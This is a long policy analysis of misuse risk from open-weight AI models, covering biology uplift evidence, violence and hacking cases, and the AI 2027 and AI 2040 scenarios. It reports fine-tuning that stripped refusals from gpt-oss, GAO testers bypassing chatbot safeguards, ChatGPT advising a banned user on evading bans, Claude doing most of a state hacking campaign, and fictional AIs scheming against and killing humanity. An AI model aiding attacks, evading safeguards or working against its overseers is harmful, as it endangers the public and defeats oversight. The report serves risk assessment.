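Participants in the trial used the best closed models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. At the lags described in the previous section, open models reached a similar level around the turn of the year, so the trial is a rough guide to what a novice could have got from an open model in early 2026. It probably understates what Kimi K3.1 Pro could offer in December, although nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a 2026 model.

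Models help novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people on eight sets of computer-based biology problems and found that those with models were about four times as accurate as those without. This contrast suggests that practical skill is still a barrier, but researchers disagree about how high it is. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, or know-how gained through practice. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a motivated amateur can learn difficult practical work from written sources. It is weaker evidence about viruses, because the living cells needed to grow them can die or become contaminated in ways that chemicals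 do not, and most of Hong's participants failed even with a fully equipped laboratory.

People who already have some training may be the bigger concern, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. In 2026, before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write plans for causing a biological catastrophe. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. There seems to be no published trial of whether models help experienced biologists in the laboratory.

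### What virology tests measure

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so most evidence on newer models comes from question sets. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses risks from biotechnology. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio chose topics that could be misused but left out overtly hazardous material.

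In 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, more than any expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

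Despite these scores, a novice with GPT-5.6 Sol may not be able to do what a virologist can. Experts wrote the questions, picking out the relevant facts and putting them in the right technical terms, whereas a beginner with a failed experiment has to work out what to ask. Some participants in Hong's trial had access to o3, which has a high virology score, and nearly all of them still failed to complete the core tasks.

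SecureBio's specialists also questioned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards. They judged that it gave experts meaningful help with work that could be used for good or harm, but that people still had to make up for its limited judgement and perspective.

Language models can also operate more specialised software, such as programs that design proteins. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding agents open these tools to novices and let experts generate and test many more designs. This may matter especially for open models, because they come closest to the frontier in coding and some of the specialised tools are also free to download. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reports that biological models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses. Experts consulted for the scan saw refinement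 over the period rather than a fundamental shift.

### What testers have found in open models

The most thorough published study of an open model's biological risk is more than a year old. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as an attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes a technically skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

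OpenAI researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model, with about 120 billion parameters, to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained it further on biology and on using a web browser, and compared it with o3 and other open models. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

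OpenAI's safety policy has a "High" level for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach it, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the tests, some other open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss, so OpenAI judged that the release would add little to what people could already download.

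OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Still, the test was demanding, and the comparison probably understated what the rival models could do, because Wallace and colleagues gave them no equivalent training. They also point out a weakness in judging a release only by what it adds. Each new open model might be only slightly more capable than the last, but enough of these small increases could add up to a dangerous level without any single release looking like a turning point.

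SecureBio's tests of the same models provide a rare measure of how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. Averaged over four question sets, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months before gpt-oss. It scored only three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open model from May 2025 that testers ran with a browser but without special training. At least on written biology questions, open models were then close behind a leading closed one.

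Evidence published in 2026 on open models mainly concerns their willingness to answer sensitive questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. The test did not check whether the answers were correct. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 92.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Scores this high barely distinguish strong models, so they don't show that the two are equally able to help with laboratory work.

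SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports a similar pattern across more models. Every open model tested refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, while the best closed model refused almost all. GPT-5.6 Sol, another leading closed model, refused 66%. Raising an open model's refusal rate would help against casual misuse but would not stop someone able to remove the refusals, as OpenAI did in its own experiment.

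Other government tests provide less evidence about biology. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, and AISI's July study of open models dealt with hacking. No public study seems to have put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model at the end of 2026, through anything like OpenAI's worst-case training, so outsiders know its biological risk mostly by inference.

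### CB-1, CB-2 and the lag

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic harm. It crosses CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if it can significantly help a more capable group, such as a moderately funded team with expert members, cause a catastrophe far worse than past ones such as COVID-19.

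Anthropic has protected its leading models as if they might be past the lower threshold. It began in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, under an earlier threshold with similar wording, because it could no longer rule out that the model gave the kind of help that threshold described. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

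A lag estimate turns these dates into a rough forecast for open models. SecureBio puts the lead of closed models at around four months. GLM-5.2 came out six months after the closed model that CAISI considers its equal, and CAISI placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. With four and eight months as the bounds, open models would match three closed models at these dates:

| Closed model | Date | Open match after 4 months | Open match after 8 months |
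|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic could not rule out significant help to novices | May 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert on the virology test | April 2026 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged to be short of CB-2 | June 2026 | October 2026 | February 2027 |

By this estimate, about a year ago open models passed the level at which Anthropic first took precautions, and they are now near the level of Mythos 5. The table doesn't show when open models will reach CB-2, because as of June Anthropic had not judged any model to be past it. If a closed model crossed CB-2 in March 2027, for example, the same lags would mean that an open model would cross it between July and November of that year.

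These dates are uncertain because the lags come mostly from tests of general ability, and biology may differ. Open developers could be further behind in biology if they lack specialised data or filter dangerous material out of training, or closer if most of the relevant knowledge is already in published text. The comparison between gpt-oss and o3 suggests a short lag, but it covers only one pair of models in 2025.

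The thresholds are also judgements. Anthropic combines test scores, expert trials and its own view of how attacks happen, and a company unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold may take precautions anyway. A model that matches Opus 4 therefore matches one that *might* have given novices significant help. The laboratory trial, whose participants could use Opus 4, did not find a large effect.

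Safeguards are easy to remove from open models, which raises the risk. Anthropic's thresholds describe what a model can do without its safeguards, but those safeguards stay on for most users of a closed model. An open model well behind the frontier may therefore give an attacker who can afford to run it more help than a stronger closed model that refuses and reports the conversation.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the current risk from novices is modest and that the risk from people with training is less certain. There is no good reason to expect open models to stay below the CB-2 threshold for long after closed models cross it. The likelihood of a pandemic would then still depend on how many people want to cause one.

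### The 2026 letter from AI company heads

In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Meta's chief AI officer, signed an open letter to American legislators about biological weapons. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) organised the letter with IFP, the think tank that estimated the value of distillation. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the text.

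The signatories' claims about current models are more cautious than some headlines about the letter. They call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They also note that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, and see a real possibility that the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors will erode. Their assessment is close to what the trials and tests support.

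The signatories want a law on synthetic DNA and RNA. Sellers, and makers of the machines that produce such material, would have to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate. Sellers would also have to keep records so investigators could trace an order that got through. The letter includes no proposal to limit training AI models or publishing their weights, which helps explain why people who disagree about AI could all sign it. They include Sayash Kapoor, a prominent sceptic of claims about powerful AI, and Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and works on open models.

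Such checks apply to an attacker's materials, so they work whether the advice came from Claude, a private copy of Kimi or a textbook. They would cost the AI companies almost nothing. The DNA companies would bear more of the burden, but several of their executives signed too.

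## Targeted violence and cyberattacks with open models

Screening DNA orders would not stop someone from planning a shooting, flying an armed drone or breaking into a hospital's computers. People already carry out these attacks without a laboratory, so an open model matters only for what it adds to the tools attackers have. It mainly offers privacy for planning, adds very little to drone attacks, and could help a great deal with hacking.

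### Planning an attack on a person or place

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) identifies at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The best-documented cases of violence involve ChatGPT, which OpenAI hosts, so they show what a provider's safeguards can achieve.

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said the answers were already public and came with warnings (The News International). The company had an interest in saying so, but a search engine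 could probably have answered the same questions. The chat records helped police reconstruct the plan.

Four months later a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. He had sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages in a year, according to Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026), and dozens of the conversations showed him to be lonely, suicidal and preoccupied with extremist violence. ChatGPT suggested crisis lines, but on the morning of the attack it also answered his questions about guns and about when the student union was busiest. According to Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026), OpenAI says it identified the account after learning of the shooting and gave the information to police. The logs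 became evidence, but apparently nobody was alerted by them before the attack.

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated review had flagged the shooter's account eight months earlier for scenarios of gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided that the case did not show a credible and imminent risk of physical harm, and banned the account instead. OpenAI told CityNews that it avoids reporting too many people to protect privacy and because an unannounced police visit can be distressing.

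The shooter got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public, according to a letter to the Canadian government from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy. ChatGPT had given tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the original account under its revised rules. A report might not have prevented the attack, since local police already knew of other worrying behaviour.

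In another case, an alert led to an arrest. In March 2026 Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old in Florida, began telling ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed the conversations and informed the FBI. Police arrested him in May, and in August he pleaded guilty to charges that included aggravated stalking and written death threats, according to Telegrafi's *Shkroi në ChatGPT planet për përdhunimin dhe vrasjen e ish-të dashurës*. He received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan. His lawyer said he owned no guns.

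Such reports to police have been rare. OpenAI, whose service has hundreds of millions of users, typically made about 15 to 30 a year as of mid-2025, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. The company reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting, but not a Texas teenager who role-played one in detail. Employees know of no violence by the teenager since. Cases like these make it hard to set a threshold that catches dangerous users without sending police to many harmless ones.

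Refusals are easier to get around. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four supplied information for a feasible bombing or an attack on the electrical grid in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted, sometimes by suspending accounts, but common techniques bypassed them. CBS News quotes GAO as writing that the details "were not novel", but that the chatbots did in hours what could have taken weeks or months. The plans had mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place. According to MeriTalk, the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical conclusions.

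Someone who runs an open model privately has no account to ban, and no reviewer can see the conversation and call the police. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) warns that locally run models could move early planning to places where it is hard to observe. Traces may remain on the user's computer, but police need a reason to seize it, and by then the attack may have happened. Zhou's arrest would have been much less likely if Zhou had used an open model. Using one would have made less difference in Las Vegas or at Florida State, where OpenAI's monitoring does not seem to have prevented either attack.

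The documented questions these attackers asked were simple enough for a small open model to answer on a good personal computer, so slowing frontier AI development would do almost nothing to prevent this use. But the attackers chose a hosted service, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter kept using ChatGPT despite the ban. Convenience apparently mattered more to them than secrecy, so monitoring closed services can still catch some people even though private alternatives exist.

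Organised groups may take more care. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed former members of Boko Haram and found that it and Islamic State West Africa Province had used ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, with specialised units and internal training, according to ADF Magazine. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also offers a hosted app, which is much easier to use than a private copy. The Decoder quotes Juelich's conclusion that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional". In one case, fighters used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles, as in a film, and eighteen died in training while eight made the jump.

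### Guiding a drone

AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, barely mentions open models. A critical post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, asks how the world could get through 2027 without high-profile drone assassinations of political leaders. The post claims that open models already run at scale in combat drones in Ukraine and the Middle East, but gives no source.

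Daniel Kokotajlo replied under the post that drone assassinations have nothing to do with AI, least of all open-weight models. An assassin would fly the drone by hand, as soldiers do in Ukraine, and could use a fibre-optic cable if the target's guards jammed radio signals. If AI became useful, it would be an image-recognition model small enough to run on the drone.

Evidence from the war in Ukraine mostly supports him. Human pilots steer most of the small attack drones there by video, and both armies control some of them through fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming can't affect. When Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in June 2025 and struck bomber bases far behind the front, President Zelensky said a corresponding number of operators had taken part.

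But Kokotajlo goes too far in saying that AI is irrelevant. Jamming often cuts a drone's radio link near the target the pilot has picked, and onboard software can then keep the drone on course. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington reported in 2025 that automatic guidance could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. This software uses small vision models that run on a cheap onboard computer, whereas Kimi K3 needs a server. Many such models are free to download, which may be what the post was referring to. The best-known family, YOLO, dates from the mid-2010s, and its creator, Joseph Redmon, gave up computer-vision research in 2020 partly because of its military uses.

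Attackers were also using drones before language models could help them. Islamic State was using modified drones in 2017, according to a caption in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). In 2018, attackers flew explosive drones at Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a speech in Caracas. A large open model might still help an amateur with the programming, though a hosted coding assistant could do much of the same work if the request looked harmless. Neither would supply explosives or get an attacker close to a guarded politician.

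### Breaking into computer systems

A large model helps attackers most with hacking, because it can do much of the work itself. AISI estimates that the best open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking.

Criminals and spies already use closed models. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, that a few of the attacks had succeeded, and that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work. The company noticed the activity, banned the accounts and notified victims. In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills who had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker exploited weak passwords and tended to move on when a target was well defended. AI let the attacker operate on a much larger scale,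 but the attacks themselves were not sophisticated.

By AISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking as closed models released after the campaign against the thirty organisations. A group with good software for directing the model could probably attempt a similar campaign with a private copy, without a provider monitoring its use.

Hackers have used an open model in at least one documented case. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write the commands it ran on infected machines. The team attributed the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access. It could not have done so if the attackers had run the model on their own server.

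Few cases of criminals using open models are publicly documented, but that would be true even if such use were common. Anthropic finds misuse of Claude by examining activity on its own service, and nobody can do the same for private copies of an open model such as Kimi. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that people are already using AI offensively in cybersecurity, but he was speaking about AI in general.

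Walsh proposes using AI agents against AI agents. Supporters of open weights, including more than a hundred companies that signed an open letter in 2026, likewise argue that criminals will get the models anyway and that defenders need equally good ones. Hugging Face, for example, turned to an open model after Claude refused to help with its forensic work.

The argument that models also help defenders works best for people who write software. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the maintainer, who may be able to fix it before anyone exploits it. The argument is weaker for those who only run the software. A hospital may take months to install a fix because it has few technicians and cannot easily switch systems off, and a better model does little about either problem. The argument also doesn't show that defenders need *open* models if developers will give them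 closed ones with fewer restrictions. Defenders without that access, or with data too confidential to send to another company, may have no alternative to open models.

### Why hacking comes first, and what can be repaired

Open models will probably cause serious harm through hacking before they do through biology. A hacker needs no cell cultures and can learn within seconds whether an attempt has worked. Developers can also score hacking and programming tasks automatically, which makes it easier to train models on both, and they have a strong commercial reason to make models better at programming. Many people are also willing to try hacking, since it is profitable and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm.

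| | Shooting or bombing | Cyberattack | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people try | Regularly | Constantly | Very rarely |
| What limits the spread of harm | The attack's location and the police response | Disconnecting machines and fixing software | Isolation, treatment and vaccines |
| What recovery can restore | Buildings and services | Most systems, data and money | Economic and social life, over years |
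| What is lost for good | Lives | Secrets, and sometimes lives | Lives, possibly millions |

The NotPetya attack of 2017 shows how much damage victims can repair. It cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate, but the shipping company Maersk reinstalled its computer network in about ten days. But some losses from hacking are permanent. A ransomware attack on the London laboratory company Synnovis in 2024 delayed blood tests, and King's College Hospital later found that the delay had contributed to a patient's death.

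The blogger Scott Alexander bases a political argument on this difference in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He expects governments to do little about hacking with open models until it has caused billions of dollars in damage, then panic and ban them. He thinks society can survive this, so safety advocates should save their political effort for dangers where society might not survive the first disaster. But a ban would not recall the models used in the attacks, so the world would have to recover by fixing software. That is feasible for most computer systems, but there is no similarly quick fix for a biological virus that is already spreading.

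Alexander thinks governments would probably get a warning in biology too. Most bioterrorists have killed nobody, and AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small AI-assisted attack to alarm governments before a catastrophic one. He acknowledges that the rarity of attempts weakens this argument. As an illustration with invented numbers, if someone makes a serious attempt once every five years on average, and AI takes two years to go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it a thousandfold, the chance of no attempt during those two years is about 67%. In that case, the warning would probably not come in time. Alexander replies that AI would make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone would get governments' attention. But a government alarmed by hacking might focus on computer security and leave DNA orders unscreened.

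## What AI 2027, AI 2040 and other scenarios say about open models

A scenario analysis describes one possible future chronologically, with dates, events and invented companies. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* in this form because they find most claims about the future frustratingly vague. They compare it to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, an exercise that is useful even if no real war would go the same way. Having to decide what happens next makes people notice questions they would miss in a general discussion.

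Leaving open models out of a scenario is a fault only if, on the scenario's own assumptions, they would change what happens. A forecast in which anyone could download a model able to design a plague needs at least a sentence explaining why nobody uses it to make one. A plan needs more, because a government that adopted it would have to do something about open models. *AI 2027* is a forecast. Its 2026 successor, *AI 2040*, is a plan that bans further advanced open-weight models.

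Omissions also matter more in texts that people in power read. Rodriguez and Cox write in their introduction to a podcast about the newer scenario that *AI 2027* has had millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance.

### Two scenarios from before AI 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI could match human researchers by about 2027. The essay mentions open models only briefly. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t* quotes his observation that almost all progress in algorithms now happens inside the leading labs, which have stopped publishing it. He therefore expected "far more divergence ahead", including between closed and open models. If he was right, open models would soon be too weak to matter much.

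That had not happened by the end of 2026, when open models trailed public closed ones by about four to seven months. The labs stopped publishing their methods, but they kept selling access to their models, and followers could learn from the outputs. Aschenbrenner may still be right if the new defences against distillation work and chip controls hold.

*How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, Joshua Clymer's February 2025 short story, never mentions open models, according to the same post. In the story, a company's AI secretly pursues its own goals and eventually attacks humanity with biological weapons. The omission is easier to defend here because Clymer wanted to show how one misaligned AI (an AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended) could take control, and open models could exist in the background without changing that plot.

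### What AI 2027 says about open models and bioweapons

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses each model to speed up research on the next one. In October 2027, a committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, a model that appears to be working against its makers. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. In the "slowdown" ending, it shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds from safer models.

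AI 2027 includes an open-weight model in early 2026, one of several public models that match or beat OpenBrain's Agent-0. Agent-0 was the company's latest public model in late 2025, so the open model is only months behind. OpenBrain responds by releasing the stronger Agent-1, and open models play no further part in the story. The LessWrong critic found the term "open source" only once, in a passing remark about activists in the slowdown ending, and concluded that open models do not appear in the scenario at all, which is almost correct.

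AI 2027 gives more attention to biological weapons. In the scenario, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025. The model could substantially help terrorists design a biological weapon because it has expert knowledge of every field and can browse the web. OpenBrain assures the government that Agent-1 will refuse such requests.

The most important passage is set in July 2027, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its best model. Outside evaluators get access a week earlier for safety testing. One of them fine-tunes the model on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at writing detailed instructions for amateurs. The government believes that terrorists who got hold of the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. But Agent-3-mini is very hard to trick into misbehaving, so terrorists get little use out of it as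 long as it runs on OpenBrain's servers.

Everything in that passage depends on the weights staying private. AI 2027 doesn't assume they will, since Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights five months earlier in the scenario. It never describes what happens when another developer publishes a model as capable as Agent-3-mini.

No terrorist uses AI to cause a pandemic in either ending of AI 2027. In the race ending, people remember the warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons as false alarms by December 2027, which makes them slower to believe new warnings about AI. In 2030, the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, humans stay in control and superintelligent AI becomes available to the public in mid-2028.

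The story contains a possible reason why open models disappear, although the authors don't connect the two. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts nationalising AI research, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. In the slowdown ending, the US president effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Together, these measures would remove most of the organisations able to publish a strong open model. In reality, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba were still separate companies in December 2026, and all three had published weights that year.

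### The exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo

The critical post appeared in the spring of 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Its author complained that the scenarios ignored open models without giving a reason. The author was not calling for regulation of open models at the time, and did not think they had to be the main storyline of every scenario.

The post makes three points. Risks from open models are harder to control than risks from closed ones, even if open models lag. Many people with access to open models have no interest in keeping the peace, whereas the scenarios mostly follow companies and governments that want some kind of order. A slowdown might increase the danger from terrorists, because the world would wait longer for what the critic calls "the superintelligent AI policeman".

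Daniel Kokotajlo answered in the comments that he and his co-authors had thought about open models a little but hadn't discussed them much, and he repeatedly stressed that he wasn't confident. The critic pressed him with an example from the slowdown ending. In February 2028, OpenBrain's researchers ask a new model, Safer-3, for the most dangerous thing it could do, and it produces a plan for making and releasing mirror life. Such organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses, so immune systems and predators might not be able to stop them. In the scenario, the release would probably destroy the biosphere. The critic argued that if open models are a year behind, almost anyone could get such a plan in February 2029.

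The critic's one-year lag was reasonable in early 2025, when Epoch AI's estimate was also about a year, but more recent estimates are shorter. The table applies both the one-year lag and the more recent estimates to the dangerous models in the story.

| Model in *AI 2027* | Date | What it could do | Open match after 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Help terrorists design a bioweapon | Spring 2026 | Mid-2026 | Late 2026 |
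| Agent-3-mini | July 2027 | Instruct amateurs | November 2027 | February 2028 | July 2028 |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Plan the release of mirror life | June 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |

Agent-3-mini is a harder case for Kokotajlo than the critic's example. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model would match Agent-3-mini several months before superintelligent AI reaches the public in mid-2028. A commenter on *AI and Biological Risk*, another LessWrong post, reads the scenario similarly, saying that Agent-1 could help capable groups with known pathogens and Agent-3 could probably enable novices to design new ones. The commenter adds that terrorists might not get these particular models, because open ones lag behind.

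**Few groups want to start a pandemic.** Kokotajlo explained the lack of engineered pandemics in 2025–2027 by saying that open models would not be good enough to build a virus by themselves, and that few groups would want to build one with their help. He said he would become much more concerned if someone could show him, for example, ten groups that would love to build such a virus and lacked only the know-how. Aum Shinrikyo nearly fits that description, but it would be hard to name nine more.

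The first part of this explanation no longer applies once an open model can do most of the intellectual work. The second part still helps, and may be stronger for mirror life, which would eventually kill the attackers too. But counting groups is a poor guide when a model can replace a team of experts, because one person might then be enough. The critic also overlooks the work needed to turn a plan into a weapon. Someone who downloaded the plan would still need a laboratory and would have to do extremely difficult work there, unless robots could do it for them.

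**A year's lag makes open models irrelevant.** Kokotajlo wrote that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AIs rapidly build better AIs, it is "so long that it means irrelevance". When the critic asked for supporting research, Kokotajlo pointed to the scenario's own forecasts and said the claim follows from how fast AI improves in them.

This reply is convincing about who will dominate the economy or win a war, but much less convincing about a virus, which is just as deadly whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. A better model makes people safer only if somebody uses it to defend them, so the reply depends on his claims about defence.

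A fast takeoff would also help Kokotajlo's argument by lengthening the lag. By September 2027, Agent-4 has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about fifty times faster than with human researchers alone. At that speed, one month produces as much progress as four years of ordinary research. An open developer without comparable AI researchers could not match that month's progress in four months, or even in twelve. Kokotajlo guessed that a minor lab might publish an equivalent of the February 2027 model sometime in 2028, though he thought even that was uncertain. If his guess is right, a match for Agent-3-mini would come later than the table suggests, and a match for Safer-3 much later.

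**Superintelligent AIs would catch the attackers.** Kokotajlo says that by 2028 companies and governments would be using huge numbers of superintelligent AIs, some with access to American intelligence data. These AIs would probably discover any terrorist group building a bioweapon. If a group released mirror life anyway, the AIs would know how to stop it, or at least how to "keep people safe as the biosphere gets wrecked".

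This is the strongest reply to the critic's example, because superintelligent AI has been available for more than half a year by February 2029. A private copy of an open model hides an attacker's questions, but purchases, travel and laboratory work would still leave traces. However, the surveillance would have to start before the attack and reach every country where someone could build a laboratory. It may come too late for an open model that matches Agent-3-mini. His fallback also treats the loss of most life on Earth as tolerable if people survive, and few readers would accept that as a reason to leave the subject out.

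In AI 2027's race ending, the superintelligent AIs are not on humanity's side. They might well stop terrorists for their own reasons, but they kill nearly everyone two years later, so a terrorist attack would not change the outcome much.

The critic also asked how a rogue AI could be terrifying in 2027 when an equivalent open model was not worth mentioning a year later. Kokotajlo answered that in the race ending, OpenBrain's side would realistically strike first at any rival that became a real threat, including terrorists and other companies, but that most or all of them would not become one. He added that space was very limited and the subject did not seem worth discussing. Lack of space is a reasonable ground for leaving out a long subplot, but AI 2027 could have added one sentence after the Agent-3-mini passage to say that no comparable open model existed, or that the authorities caught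 anyone who misused one.

His answers are consistent with each other, but nearly all of them depend on AI improving as fast as it does in the scenario. AI 2027 says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower. About 11 months pass between the release of Agent-3-mini and public superintelligence. At a fifth of that speed, the gap would be about four and a half years. Even if open models lagged by a full year, people could have an open equivalent of Agent-3-mini for about three and a half years before superintelligent AI was available to help stop them. Kokotajlo suggested that the critic write a short alternative scenario, which would be a good way to explore this slower case.

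Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks scenarios should give local AI a protective role. According to a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending nobody ever learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone, and that academics or small companies might eventually manage it with a human-level model, but too late. Publishing weights lets people run a model privately, but doesn't ensure that the model shares their goals.

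### How AI 2040 would slow development

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, which presents what its authors think governments should do. In its main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The authors expect it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Scott Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the plan assumes an America that makes only good choices, while other countries act as they normally would. He presents it as a minimum standard for judging what politicians propose.

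Kokotajlo had relied on superintelligent AIs to catch anyone who misused an open model, but Plan A delays them until 2040. For about ten years, people have to manage very capable AI with ordinary institutions and weaker models, a problem that does not arise in *AI 2027*.

The plan relies mainly on controlling computing power. Governments can see how all AI chips are used, and models run almost entirely in data centres that they can monitor. Each country can also destroy the other's AI computing power, but only if it is willing to lose its own. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* sums up the approach as a treaty about compute in place of voluntary promises by labs.

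Besides the monitoring, the scenario includes limits on capability. The two countries ban runaway intelligence explosions, and the Consortium (the scenario's name for the governments in the agreement) wants publicly released AIs to be bad at AI research. At one point it pauses progress altogether. Rodriguez and Cox still describe economic growth as roughly doubling every year, even with the slowdown.

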